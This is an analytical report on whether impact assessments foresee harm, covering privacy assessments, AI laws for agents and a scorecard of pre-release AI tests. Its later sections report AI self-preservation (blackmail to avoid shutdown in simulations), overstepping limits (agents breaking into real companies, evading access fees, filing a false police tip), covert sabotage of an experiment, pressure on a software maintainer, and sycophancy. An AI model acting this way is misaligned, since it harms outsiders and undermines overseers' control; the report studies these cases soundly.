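The Department of Health and Social Care launched NHS Test and Trace on 28 May 2020 to find people with Covid-19 and trace their contacts. The programme had about 18,000 call handlers and collected so much health data that it clearly required a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). *Data privacy and the Information Commissioner's Office during a crisis* (2023), a report by the British campaign group Open Rights Group, describes what happened when the group's lawyers asked to see one.

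The department first replied that it had carried out DPIAs for testing and for the "contact tracing advisory service". By 23 June it had conceded that it had not done one for the whole programme, and three days later it explained that the "service" was the programme's website. Government lawyers formally admitted the omission on 15 July. According to ITPro's *UK gov admits Track and Trace scheme 'breaches GDPR'*, the lawyers called a full DPIA preferable but cited the pace and scale of the work. The health secretary, Matt Hancock, told Parliament that he would not be held back by bureaucracy.

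The department had made no prediction for the whole programme, so the question is what a DPIA would have foreseen. Open Rights Group lists three kinds of harm that followed: staff leaked contact-tracing data on social media, people used the data to harass women, and records went missing because someone had kept them in a spreadsheet. It argues that a DPIA could have identified and mitigated these risks. The regulator, the ICO, rejected the report's views in general terms in its *Statement in response to the Open Rights Group's report* (2023). In July 2020, the department said there was no evidence of unlawful use of the data (Research Live, 2020).

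Open Rights Group is probably right about the leaks, at least in that an assessment would have identified the risk. Any competent assessor would have noted that some of the thousands of people working on the programme might misuse the data. An assessor could also have identified the risk of data loss, but to foresee how it would happen, they would have needed to know how the laboratories' results moved between computers. A warning would have protected patients only if the department had acted on it, for instance by restricting which records each call handler could open.

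There is better evidence that an assessment would have improved the rules on keeping data. The department had planned to keep people's data for 20 years, but cut this to eight when the lawyers asked why, without giving a reason for either figure. Anyone carrying out a DPIA has to consider whether the processing is necessary, so the department would have faced the same question before anyone handed over their details.

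The ICO audited the programme in the summer of 2021, more than a year after the launch, and found that key data protection requirements were "not yet in place". It attributed this to how quickly the department had set up the programme, and recommended better staff training, guidance on privacy risk assessments and regular checks on contractors. The department eventually had a DPIA for the programme, but refused to give a copy to a member of the public who asked for one. The ICO upheld the refusal in *Department of Health and Social Care* (2021) because the document related to the making of government policy. Outsiders therefore could not compare even this late assessment with what had happened.

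### Why accuracy is so hard to measure

To audit a prediction, someone has to read it, observe the outcome and connect the two. Kuipers and colleagues could do this for mines because the impact statements were public records, state agencies had tested the streams, and a mine's pollution usually shows up close to the mine.

Auditors would struggle even to obtain the predictions made in privacy impact assessments (PIAs). Iwaya and colleagues report that government bodies often keep their PIAs private or make them hard to find on their websites, and that companies publish almost none. Some organisations fear exposing sensitive details of their systems. Others think staff would be less frank about weaknesses if the public could read their comments. If staff would be less frank, publishing every assessment would make auditing easier but might make the assessments worse.

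Privacy harms are also harder to detect than water pollution. A woman who gets threatening calls may not know that her number came from a contact tracer. A teenager who stops asking a chatbot about an illness, for fear of who might read the questions, leaves no record of that decision. These effects are spread thinly over many people, and often no one has enough reason to investigate.

Undetected harm can make poor forecasts look good. Suppose that 400 companies each rate the chance of a leak in the coming year as "remote", meaning 1 in 20. If they are right, there will be about 20 leaks. If there are actually 60 but only a quarter are detected, an auditor will count 15 and conclude that the companies were slightly too pessimistic. In practice, the auditor would first have to guess what "remote" meant, because a DPIA can use the word without giving a number.

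The missing documents and hidden harms do not show that privacy assessments have failed, because they would prevent an audit whether the forecasts were good or bad. If a company drops a risky feature because of a DPIA, the harm never occurs, and there is no way to tell whether the warning was correct. The cases that become public are mostly ones that a regulator or campaign group chose to pursue, so they cannot show how often assessments go wrong. Environmental forecasts also once went unchecked. Auditors later found that the forecasts for American mines were poor, but that most of the British planning predictions they could check were accurate.

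Companies may already hold some of the data that an audit needs. Snap kept a daily log of problems with My AI's responses from April to June 2023, which the ICO used as evidence that people were sharing sensitive information. An auditor could compare this log with the DPIA that Snap completed on 13 April, to see which of the harms Snap rated as probable had appeared by the end of June. The log would not show harms outside the conversation, such as someone reading a teenager's messages without permission.

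## Do the legal duties to assess AI fit open-ended agents?

A DPIA covers only what a system does with people's data. Newer laws require assessments of AI for other harms, such as unfair hiring or help with a cyberattack. Depending on the law, the assessor starts from the use a company intends for its system, a decision an official wants to automate, or a list of disasters to prevent. The starting point matters a great deal for an AI agent because nobody knows in advance which tasks its users will give it.

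### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has the most detailed rules, and its strictest duties for AI systems apply to those it calls "high-risk". A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its maker intends it for a use the Act lists in eight areas. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives sorting CVs, scoring exams and credit scoring as examples of these uses.

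Article 9 applies to the provider, the company that puts a high-risk system on the market. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provider must identify the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" of using the system for its intended purpose, estimate them, and take measures until it judges the remaining risk acceptable. The estimate must also cover foreseeable misuse. Before release, the provider must test the system against metrics and thresholds it set beforehand, which would give an auditor something definite to check.

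Article 27 requires some deployers (organisations that use a high-risk system) to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. According to the European Commission's *Recital 96*, these deployers include public bodies, private companies that provide public services such as housing or healthcare, and some banks and insurers.

In July 2026 EU legislators postponed both duties. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, mentions delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

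The duties on general-purpose AI models already apply. Under Article 55, the provider of a model powerful enough to pose "systemic risk", meaning harm on a large scale, must test the model and reduce those risks. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt explain in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) how a voluntary Code of Practice fills in the details. A provider that follows the code is presumed to comply with the act. It must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other risks that arise from what the model can do. The code also covers who does this work inside the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance.

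In Canada, federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use software to make or support decisions about the public. The assessment is an online questionnaire that scores the system and places it on one of four levels. Higher levels require stricter safeguards, such as a human making the final decision. Good enough answers about safeguards reduce the score by 15 per cent, so a department, like the American mining companies, gets credit for mitigation before anyone has seen it work.

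California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks, and to summarise their assessments when they release a new model. Under the law, a catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. New York's RAISE Act will also require large developers to publish safety frameworks.

| Duty | Who assesses | What they assess | Who sees the result | Status in December 2026 |
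|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Provider of the system | Risks of a high-risk system in its intended use | National authorities | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies and some private deployers | Effects of a high-risk system on people's rights | National market surveillance authority | Applies from December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and Code of Practice | Provider of the model, with outside evaluators | Large-scale risks of the model | The EU's AI Office | In force |
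| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Federal department | One system for making decisions | The public | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Large developer | Catastrophic risks of its most advanced models | The public, in summary | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developer | Severe risks of its most advanced models | The public, in part | Applies from January 2027 |

In every row, the organisation that wants to release or use the AI also assesses it. Only the EU's code gives outside evaluators a formal role.

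### Purposes that users choose later

The AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use", as described in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. This works for a program that ranks job applicants, because its provider knows who will be affected, can guess what might go wrong, and can measure how often the program rejects a good candidate. But the provider of a general office agent intends it to do whatever a customer's staff ask, and the staff decide that one request at a time.

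Before 2026 it was unclear whether a provider could avoid the high-risk rules just by not mentioning any of the listed uses. In draft guidelines published in May 2026, the European Commission says it cannot. A system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising suggests otherwise. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) interprets this as effectively presuming that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and notes that many providers openly advertise theirs for recruitment, legal research and public administration. The guidelines are still a draft, and even the final version will not bind the courts.

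The draft makes assessments harder to avoid without making them easier to carry out. A provider that accepts the high-risk label has to foresee the risks of every listed use its agent could serve and set suitable thresholds for each. It can't infer from an acceptable error rate for sorting CVs what rate would be acceptable for marking exams or judging who qualifies for a benefit.

The alternative is for the provider to exclude the listed uses and enforce that exclusion in the product. *Intentionality Unlocked*, a commentary by the European democracy organisation EPD, quotes the draft as keeping a general-purpose system outside the high-risk category if it has sufficient safeguards against being used to influence elections. A provider that successfully excludes every listed use in this way owes no Article 9 assessment.

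Customers may still use the agent for one of those purposes. Under Article 25 of the amended act, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties, including Article 9. The original provider must help, for example by sharing known failure modes and giving access for testing, unless it clearly specified that its system should not be changed into a high-risk one. So if a firm's personnel manager starts ranking applicants with an office agent, the firm might have to assess a system it did not build, without the original provider's help. It is unclear whether one manager's use counts as changing the purpose, and the European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

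Canada's questionnaire avoids some of this because it starts from a decision. A department that wants an agent to approve fishing licences can describe the decision, the applicants and the consequences of a mistake. But if an official asks an ordinary office agent which applications look doubtful, there is no new project to prompt anyone to open the questionnaire.

SB 53 and the EU's code depend least on what an agent is for. Testers can give an agent tools and see whether it can break into a computer network, whatever customers plan to do with it. They therefore suit open-ended agents better, but they address only harm on a very large scale, so neither would cover the purchasing agent that split a £36,000 order to avoid needing its manager's approval.

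### An office agent at a city council

Suppose a city council in the EU wants to give a general office agent to 2,000 staff. The agent can read and send email, open shared files, manage calendars and browse the web. Its provider advertises it for "all your office work", so it would count as high-risk under the draft guidelines. The council, a public body, decides to complete an Article 27 assessment early. The article has six parts.

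| Part of the assessment | What the council can write | What it cannot know |
|---|---|---|
| Processes in which it will use the system | Taking minutes, drafting letters, arranging meetings | Uses that staff invent later, such as sorting housing applications by urgency |
| Period and frequency of use | Contract dates, number of users, a daily limit on tasks | How often a task will touch a decision about someone's rights |
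| People likely to be affected | Staff, and residents who write to the council | People who appear in files the agent opens, such as a neighbour named in a complaint |
| Specific risks of harm to them | Letters to the wrong person, false statements in summaries | Risks of the unlisted uses, and how likely any of the risks are |
| Human oversight | Staff must approve every email that leaves the council | Whether they will still read the emails properly after the first few hundred |
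| Measures if harm occurs | Who switches the agent off, who handles complaints, how to restore files | Very little |

The council can fill in the parts about its own arrangements, but it has trouble with the parts about the agent's future tasks, and the risks depend on those tasks. On the three levels of anticipation, it can name many harms, but it can't estimate their likelihood and has little hope of foreseeing how one would come about. Such an assessment may still be useful, since its last part will help no matter what goes wrong.

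The agent handles personal data on a large scale, so the council probably needs a DPIA under Article 35 of the GDPR as well. Describing the processing raises the same problem as the first row of the table. Assessing necessity is even harder. The agent doesn't need the email archive to arrange a meeting, only the calendar, but it does need the archive to find out what the council promised a contractor in 2019. The council can say whether access is necessary for each of these tasks, but not for "office work" as a whole. If it writes that the agent needs everything because it might be asked anything, the necessity test no longer limits what the agent collects.

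The 2026 amendments let a deployer copy relevant parts of its DPIA into the Article 27 assessment, or refer to them. This saves paperwork but carries any gaps in those parts into the Article 27 assessment.

Article 27 applies to the first use of a system, and the deployer must update the assessment when any of its elements changes. The assessment of a program that ranks applicants may need updating once a year. But if one in 50 of the council's staff finds a new kind of task for the agent each month, the council will have 40 new uses to consider each month. It will either fall behind or describe the uses so broadly, for example as "supporting staff in administrative work", that nothing ever counts as a change. Like the vague forecasts in environmental statements, a description that broad could never be wrong.

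### The case against the EU rules

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act suits ordinary AI systems but not agents. In their view, the Act is based on the assumptions that a system has clear boundaries when it enters use, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that the law can divide responsibility neatly between the companies involved. These assumptions are all weaker for agents, because agents adapt their behaviour over long sequences of actions and depend on tools that someone else has connected.

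Gardhouse and colleagues object that the act's performance standards presuppose a right answer. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which a tester can measure for a program that recognises images. But an agent that allocates limited housing assistance has to balance need, efficiency and local policy, and no single allocation is correct. The act's requirement of robustness fits agents better, but they find that the act treats it mainly as resistance to technical faults. A backup system, for example, helps when a component breaks but doesn't stop a working agent from pursuing its goal in a way nobody wanted.

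Gardhouse and colleagues give Article 9 more credit, since it requires providers to keep reviewing risks throughout a system's life. But it covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. They conclude that it arguably fails to deal with harm from emergent behaviour that providers did not foresee. This seems right for the first occurrence of a harm. Once a provider has discovered an unexpected behaviour, though, it is a known risk, and the next review has to cover it if better design could help. Article 9 may therefore be a reasonable way to learn from unexpected behaviour, even if it rarely prevents the first harm.

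The division of labour between provider and deployer is a harder problem to fix. The provider knows most about how the model behaves, but the deployer chooses its tools and permissions. The deployer's only duties concerning performance are to monitor the system and keep logs. If the council's IT department connected the agent to the housing database, this might change the risks more than anything in the provider's assessment.

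Gardhouse and colleagues rate the Code of Practice highest. It requires open-ended tests for emergent properties, including tests of the model as part of an agent with tools, and a margin of safety for what the tests may have missed. But they doubt that the Code's safeguards would stop an agent that drifts into bad strategies over a long task, because those safeguards work best against a single harmful request or action.

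Gardhouse and colleagues illustrate the limits of foresight with a vending machine business that the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run. Employees talked the agent into steep discounts, and the business lost money. Gardhouse and colleagues say the researchers could not have anticipated the creative methods that customers used. That may be true of the methods, but anyone with retail experience could have predicted that customers would haggle, and a minimum price enforced by the till would have limited the losses.

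Their case rests on the wording of the law because the high-risk duties have not yet taken effect. Regulators could interpret that wording more generously for agents, as the draft guidelines already do for intended purpose. But interpretation cannot supply the missing facts. Even if a regulator required the council to list its agent's tasks, the council would still not know what they are.

### Making the agent small enough to assess

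Organisations also face this problem when no AI law applies. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes how companies approve new technology. Conventional risk management requires companies to list the full scope of each new activity and assess it before it starts. The possible activities of a general agent cannot be fully listed, and its behaviour varies from one run to the next. Risk assessors therefore refuse to approve such agents, and many never get past the experimental stage. Companies usually respond by restricting what an agent can do until it can be assessed this way.

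The market in mid-2026 largely fit this account. Reid and colleagues consulted people at insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and startups. They found that staff inside companies commonly used fairly flexible agents for work that a person or a program could check, such as writing code, while agents that dealt with customers commonly had narrow jobs and strict guardrails. Even most of the agent startups they knew of sold tightly restricted products. These are impressions from a selection of firms, without figures, and assessment may not be the main cause of these restrictions. A bank also restricts its customer service agent because it fears bad publicity, or because the agent is not reliable enough to do more.

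Restricting an agent's tasks and access makes it easier to assess. The council could replace its office agent with one that only arranges meetings. This agent could read calendars and room bookings, and create, move or cancel meetings, but would have no access to email, files or the web. The council could then name the process and the people affected, show that the agent needs the calendar data, and run a trial to measure how often bookings go wrong.

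The assessors still can't foresee every path. An agent that chooses among ten actions at each of five steps can follow 100,000 different sequences. But the assessors don't need to foresee them all, because in none of them can the agent do anything worse than disrupt the council's meetings or reveal something from a calendar. Restricting the agent lets them assess the harm it is able to do without predicting which actions it will take.

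The answer is reliable only if the restriction works, so someone has to confirm that the agent cannot reach the files through, for example, a forgotten login or a tool that runs code. Reid and colleagues recommend containment tests, in which specialists take the model's place and try to break out of the limits. An organisation that skips these tests is assuming that its limits work.

Restriction also makes an agent less useful. If 150 of every 1,000 tasks that staff gave the general agent were arranging meetings, the new agent cannot do the other 850. Some of these may have been the most valuable, since a flexible agent is worth having for the odd jobs that nobody would write a program to do. Staff may also turn to agents of their own. Reid and colleagues note that consumers can adopt powerful general agents without anyone's approval. If a council approves only the meeting agent, its staff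 could end up putting residents' letters through software that the council never assessed.

The council also has options between the general agent and the meeting agent. It could allow the agent to read email but not send it, or to open housing files only for tasks an officer has approved. Reid and colleagues suggest that an organisation might approve an agent's plans one by one instead of approving the agent, or treat the agent like an apprentice, who earns wider duties through a record of good work. They concede that an agent, unlike an apprentice, cannot answer for its mistakes or face a penalty. Under both ideas, much of the assessment would happen after the agent has started work.

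### Guidance from regulators, and the missing record

Several authorities issued advice on agents in 2026, and much of it points towards restriction. In January, Singapore's media and technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, published a governance framework that tells organisations to limit the risks at the outset by choosing suitable tasks and restricting an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data. The same month, the UK's ICO published a report on agents and data protection. One risk it listed was that organisations would define their purposes too broadly in order to leave room for open-ended tasks, as the council would be doing with "office work". Australia's signals intelligence agency and its partners in the Five Eyes alliance published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*.

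Reid and colleagues recommend the Singaporean and Five Eyes documents as a starting point for governing a single agent. They also warn that experts do not agree on how to prevent many single-agent failures, or even on how to measure their frequency. An organisation can therefore follow all the advice and still be unable to quantify how likely these failures are.

There is very little evidence on whether completed AI impact assessments predict harm. The EU's high-risk duties will not require any assessments until December 2027. Canada's completed questionnaires are public, which removes one obstacle that auditors of privacy assessments face. However, the questionnaire's score reflects how much is at stake in a decision and how well the department has prepared. It does not forecast how many people the system will treat wrongly, so an auditor could check whether a department named the right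 harms but not whether it correctly judged how often they would occur.

Information about outcomes is scarce too. Reid and colleagues find that public databases mostly record agents' dramatic failures, and that companies do not disclose the subtler ones they discover internally. The developers' own tests are better documented because system cards describe them, and some of the tested models have since been in use for months.

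## What have tests before release caught, and what have they missed?

Developers and outside testers have described several cases in enough detail to compare what they expected of a model with what it did. These accounts are a poor substitute for the audit of American mines, because hardly anyone had written down a forecast specific enough to check. But they do show which kinds of behaviour the testers already had in mind and how the problems were discovered.

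### How testers examine a model

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes tests of the models' capabilities in three areas that could lead to catastrophe: weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), cyberattacks, and a model's ability to work on its own. The testers tried versions of each model from different points in training, some without the usual safety training, to draw out the model's full ability, a practice known as elicitation. They then gave the company's leaders a report with the scores of every version.

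The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests AI companies' models. Its *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, explains that it measured hacking ability by telling agents to try to break into simulated networks. The developers' misuse filters were switched off, and the agents had internet access, as a skilled human attacker would.

A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do when it has a choice. The simplest kind sends the model a single request and grades its reply. In one such test, with tens of thousands of prompts, Claude Opus 4 replied harmlessly to 98.43 per cent of clearly harmful requests. That is reassuring about a chatbot, but an agent may receive a harmless request and do something harmful hours later. Other tests therefore have the model carry out a task. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested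 four models as coding assistants in an AI laboratory to see whether they would sabotage safety research, and found no confirmed case.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports alignment audits that used a tool called Petri, in which an auditor model runs a simulated workplace for the model under test and a third model reads the transcript and classifies what happened. In one scenario, the agent worked for a fictional research team and objected to an experiment it had to run. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. One other model did so once, and the remaining ten never did in 200 runs.

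Twenty runs can show that a behaviour recurs, but they are weak evidence that a model lacks it. A model that behaves well in all 20 runs might still misbehave up to 16 per cent of the time, by the method Lynch and colleagues use for their error bars. They also deliberately looked for scenarios that would produce failures, and adjusted them to particular models, so their misbehaviour rates do not predict how often models would misbehave in real offices.

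Developers also let some people try a model before releasing it to everyone. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how experienced staff talk to each new version at length, in what they call "vibe checks". A small number of users then receive it, and the company compares their ratings and habits with those of other users.

### A scorecard of seven cases

The table scores seven cases on the three levels of anticipation. A harm counts as named if testers had found or discussed that kind of behaviour before it did damage. An estimate or a path counts only if someone stated it beforehand. Some cases are much more serious than others, and the GPT-4o case involves a chatbot, not an agent.

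| Case | Did anyone name the harm? | Did anyone estimate its likelihood or size? | Did anyone foresee the path? | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 resorts to blackmail in simulations (May 2025) | Yes | No | Only the staged one | Tests before release |
| Claude Mythos Preview shows a leap in hacking ability (April 2026) | Yes | The ability, but not the harm | No | Tests before general release |
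| GPT-4o flatters its users (April 2025) | Yes | No | No | Use after release |
| Claude models break into real systems (disclosed July to September 2026) | Yes, in milder form | No | No | Search of old test records |
| Agents target real people during a UK test (July 2026) | In part | No | No | Security alert during the test |
| Claude models overstep on real websites (disclosed October 2026) | In part | No | No | The developer's own investigation |
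| An agent attacks a programmer's reputation (2026) | Yes, in earlier simulations | No | No | Use after release |

As in the environmental audits, testers were far better at naming harms than estimating them. However, several of the "yes" entries depend on reading broad categories generously.

### Two findings that came before release

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 included the company's first detailed assessment of whether a model might act against its developer's intentions. The card lists "opportunistic blackmail" among findings about deception, hidden goals and self-preservation. In these experiments, according to Lynch and colleagues, models in fictional workplaces would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. Models from other companies also took harmful actions in simulations involving blackmail, corporate espionage and murder.

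The testers contrived these situations, so the finding doesn't show how often a working agent would face such a choice, or what it would do if the people were real. Anthropic still released Claude Opus 4. It applied stricter safeguards than it had to the model's predecessor, but it did so because it could not rule out that the model would give dangerous help with weapons, rather than because of this finding.

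After the finding, Anthropic worked on the blackmail behaviour and now says it has fully removed it from newer models, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. Lynch and colleagues more cautiously report substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. In new scenarios they created in 2026, they found four other failures in models from several companies, including help with fraud and secret changes to code. Developers who fix a behaviour in one scenario therefore still need to test the model in others.

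Concern about Claude Mythos Preview's abilities led Anthropic to restrict its release. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* reports that in April 2026 the company limited the model to 40 large technology firms, to give them time to fix weaknesses in their software before hackers could exploit them. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gave outside support for the concern, calling the model a step up from earlier ones, with a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks.

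A model's hacking ability is easier to assess before release than its conduct. A model that can break into a realistic simulated network can probably break into some real ones, and testers can establish this without knowing who will use the model or against whom. But the damage depends on how many attackers get access and how fast companies repair their software, and no test of the model measures either. Anthropic's restriction also makes its warning hard to check, because if few attacks follow, either the restriction worked or the danger was smaller than Anthropic thought.

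The assessment soon went out of date. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that UK AISI tested a newer version of the model about a month after the launch. The newer version completed one simulated network in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. Restricting access to the model was a form of mitigation, but it could fail. Anthropic was at the time investigating a report that members of a private online forum had reached the restricted model through a system reserved for its contractors.

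### The warning that OpenAI overruled

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI's staff could see from early use that the model was not behaving as intended. They changed its standing instructions that night, and on Monday they started restoring the old version, which took about a day.

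OpenAI already knew about this kind of harm. Staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, the company's published rules for its models discourage it, and its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on a chatbot. But the checks before a launch included none of this work, so OpenAI had no measurement of how sycophantic the update was.

In the checks OpenAI did run, the automated tests looked good and users in the small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the favourable results, despite the testers' unease, and later said this was "the wrong call".

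Whether the company should always heed such unease depends on how often testers are uneasy about versions that turn out fine, and OpenAI's account does not include that figure. If they have doubts about every second update, one more doubt is weak evidence of a problem. The trial had a clearer defect, because it measured whether people liked the model, and people often like flattery. Running it with ten times as many users would have produced the same wrong answer with more confidence.

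Nobody foresaw how the problem would arise either. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI has since said it will let behavioural problems block a launch. It had previously used its tests of deception and false statements more to track general progress than to stop a particular release.

### Break-ins during Anthropic's tests

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched the records of its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three incidents found in 141,006 runs. In August the company found a fourth incident among records that the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious. In September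 Anthropic published a fuller assessment of the incidents.

In each test, Claude had to find a secret piece of data in a fictional setting, and its instructions said that it had no internet access. In fact it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that had built the test environments. The incidents comprised seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and four models:

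- Claude Opus 4.7, in four of the runs, attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. It copied user data and deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public library of code. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application, but stopped when it realised that the company was real. Later reruns suggest that the stop was partly luck.
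- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it found that it could not abandon its task.

Anthropic attributes the conduct to recklessness in pursuit of a task and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The company had already described milder forms of both in its system cards. Claude Fable 5 had reasoned itself into price-fixing in a simulated business, and Claude Mythos Preview had searched for users' login details. Even so, Anthropic says its testing before release "did not anticipate" the incidents. It had never tried a hacking exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real and had no solution within the permitted limits.

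"Recklessness" covers both an agent that deletes an old file without asking and one that breaks into a stranger's database. Someone who reads about the first in a system card would not know to expect the second. Like the prediction of "some decline" in a river's trout, the label is too broad to show how serious the harm could be.

Anthropic had also published more formal judgements of risk. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's deployed models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. The break-ins were not catastrophes and involved newer models, so they neither confirm nor refute this estimate. An April 2026 Anthropic report on the risks of Mythos Preview considered a model tampering with the systems of an organisation that had given it access. That scenario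 is closer to the break-ins, but their victims were outsiders who had given the models no access.

The tests of Mythos 5 had produced one faint warning. Anthropic trained two versions of the model, one with extra exercises in respecting limits and one without. The version without them did slightly worse in the alignment tests, but the gap was no larger than the usual variation between training runs. Staff also found this version much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. Like OpenAI, it gave more weight to evidence that people preferred the product than to a small sign of trouble. Anthropic now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake.

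These incidents are limited evidence of how Claude behaves in ordinary use. The models were told to attack something but not which systems were off limits. They also ran without the filters that Anthropic puts on its released models. Those filters would have blocked the three incidents that Anthropic studied closely. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

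Six of the seven runs came from the first search, or about one in 23,500 of the runs examined. That search covered every run in which Claude could have got online, whether or not it did, so the rate among runs that reached real systems must be higher. That higher rate is the one that matters to someone who connects an agent to the internet on purpose.

Anthropic also revised its explanation of the incidents. On 30 July it called them closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, reasoning that the models had believed the internet was part of the simulation. Six weeks later it said it should not have relied so heavily on Claude's statements about its beliefs. An auditor who scored the case in August would have recorded little more than a wrongly configured test.

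### The UK test that reached real people

UK AISI deliberately gave the agents in its test internet access, and between 25 and 28 July 2026 some of them used it against real people and organisations. The institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip harmful code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI found no resulting harm in the real world, though it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

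The overall rate was 8 per cent, but rates differed widely between models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected, or 21 per cent. One of the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was affected, and none of the 44 runs with the other five models. The 21 per cent figure is uncertain because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions in public view, and later agents found and used them.

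Mythos 5 also carried out the break-in that worried Anthropic most. Two organisations with different test set-ups both saw it misbehave, which makes it harder to blame either set-up alone. But the tests had much in common, as UK AISI had also switched off the developers' filters and set a very hard task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. This mistake doesn't explain all the misbehaviour, since in other runs an agent misbehaved even though it had all it needed to solve the task properly.

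UK AISI had given agents internet access so that they could download tools, and did not expect them to use it to approach people. It had not told them to leave people alone, because models with alignment training had not seemed to need that instruction. It had accepted the risks of internet access for earlier, weaker models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough when it began testing stronger ones.

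### Real websites and ordinary work

The break-ins and the UK incident all began with an instruction to hack something. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder misconduct in tests and staff projects, including some where the task had nothing to do with hacking. The company says the cases had "minimal real-world impact". They fall into four groups: exploiting a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, getting data protected by a fee or an access check, and evading limits on a tool for fetching web pages.

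On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 used a Philadelphia police form to submit a made-up tip about someone seen near the scene of an unsolved murder. Its job was to invent small tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, and one page was about the murder. The police system marked the tip as spam. *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Anthropic discovered what had happened only on 28 September, ten weeks later. *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the authorities criticised the company for the delay.

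Anthropic had considered what could go wrong in this test and instructed Claude never to log in, create an account, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The instructions did not mention forms in general. Claude left the fields for a name and contact details empty, so it arguably followed every rule. In an environmental assessment, this omission would count as a failure of scoping.

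In another case, an Anthropic researcher was using Claude Mythos 5 for a statistics project when the model found a way to query a state agency's database without paying the access fee. Nobody had asked for an attack, and this was not a simulation. Anthropic describes most of the October cases as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop. This behaviour is similar to the recklessness in the break-ins but much milder, and it weakens the argument that only a hacking test could elicit such conduct.

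There are fewer good accounts of agents working outside their developers' offices. The vending-machine agent that gave away discounts was also part of an Anthropic project. Lynch and colleagues mention one case from public use, involving OpenClaw, software that gives an agent tools and broad permissions for personal tasks. An OpenClaw agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. When the volunteer in charge rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on the volunteer to try to force them to reconsider.

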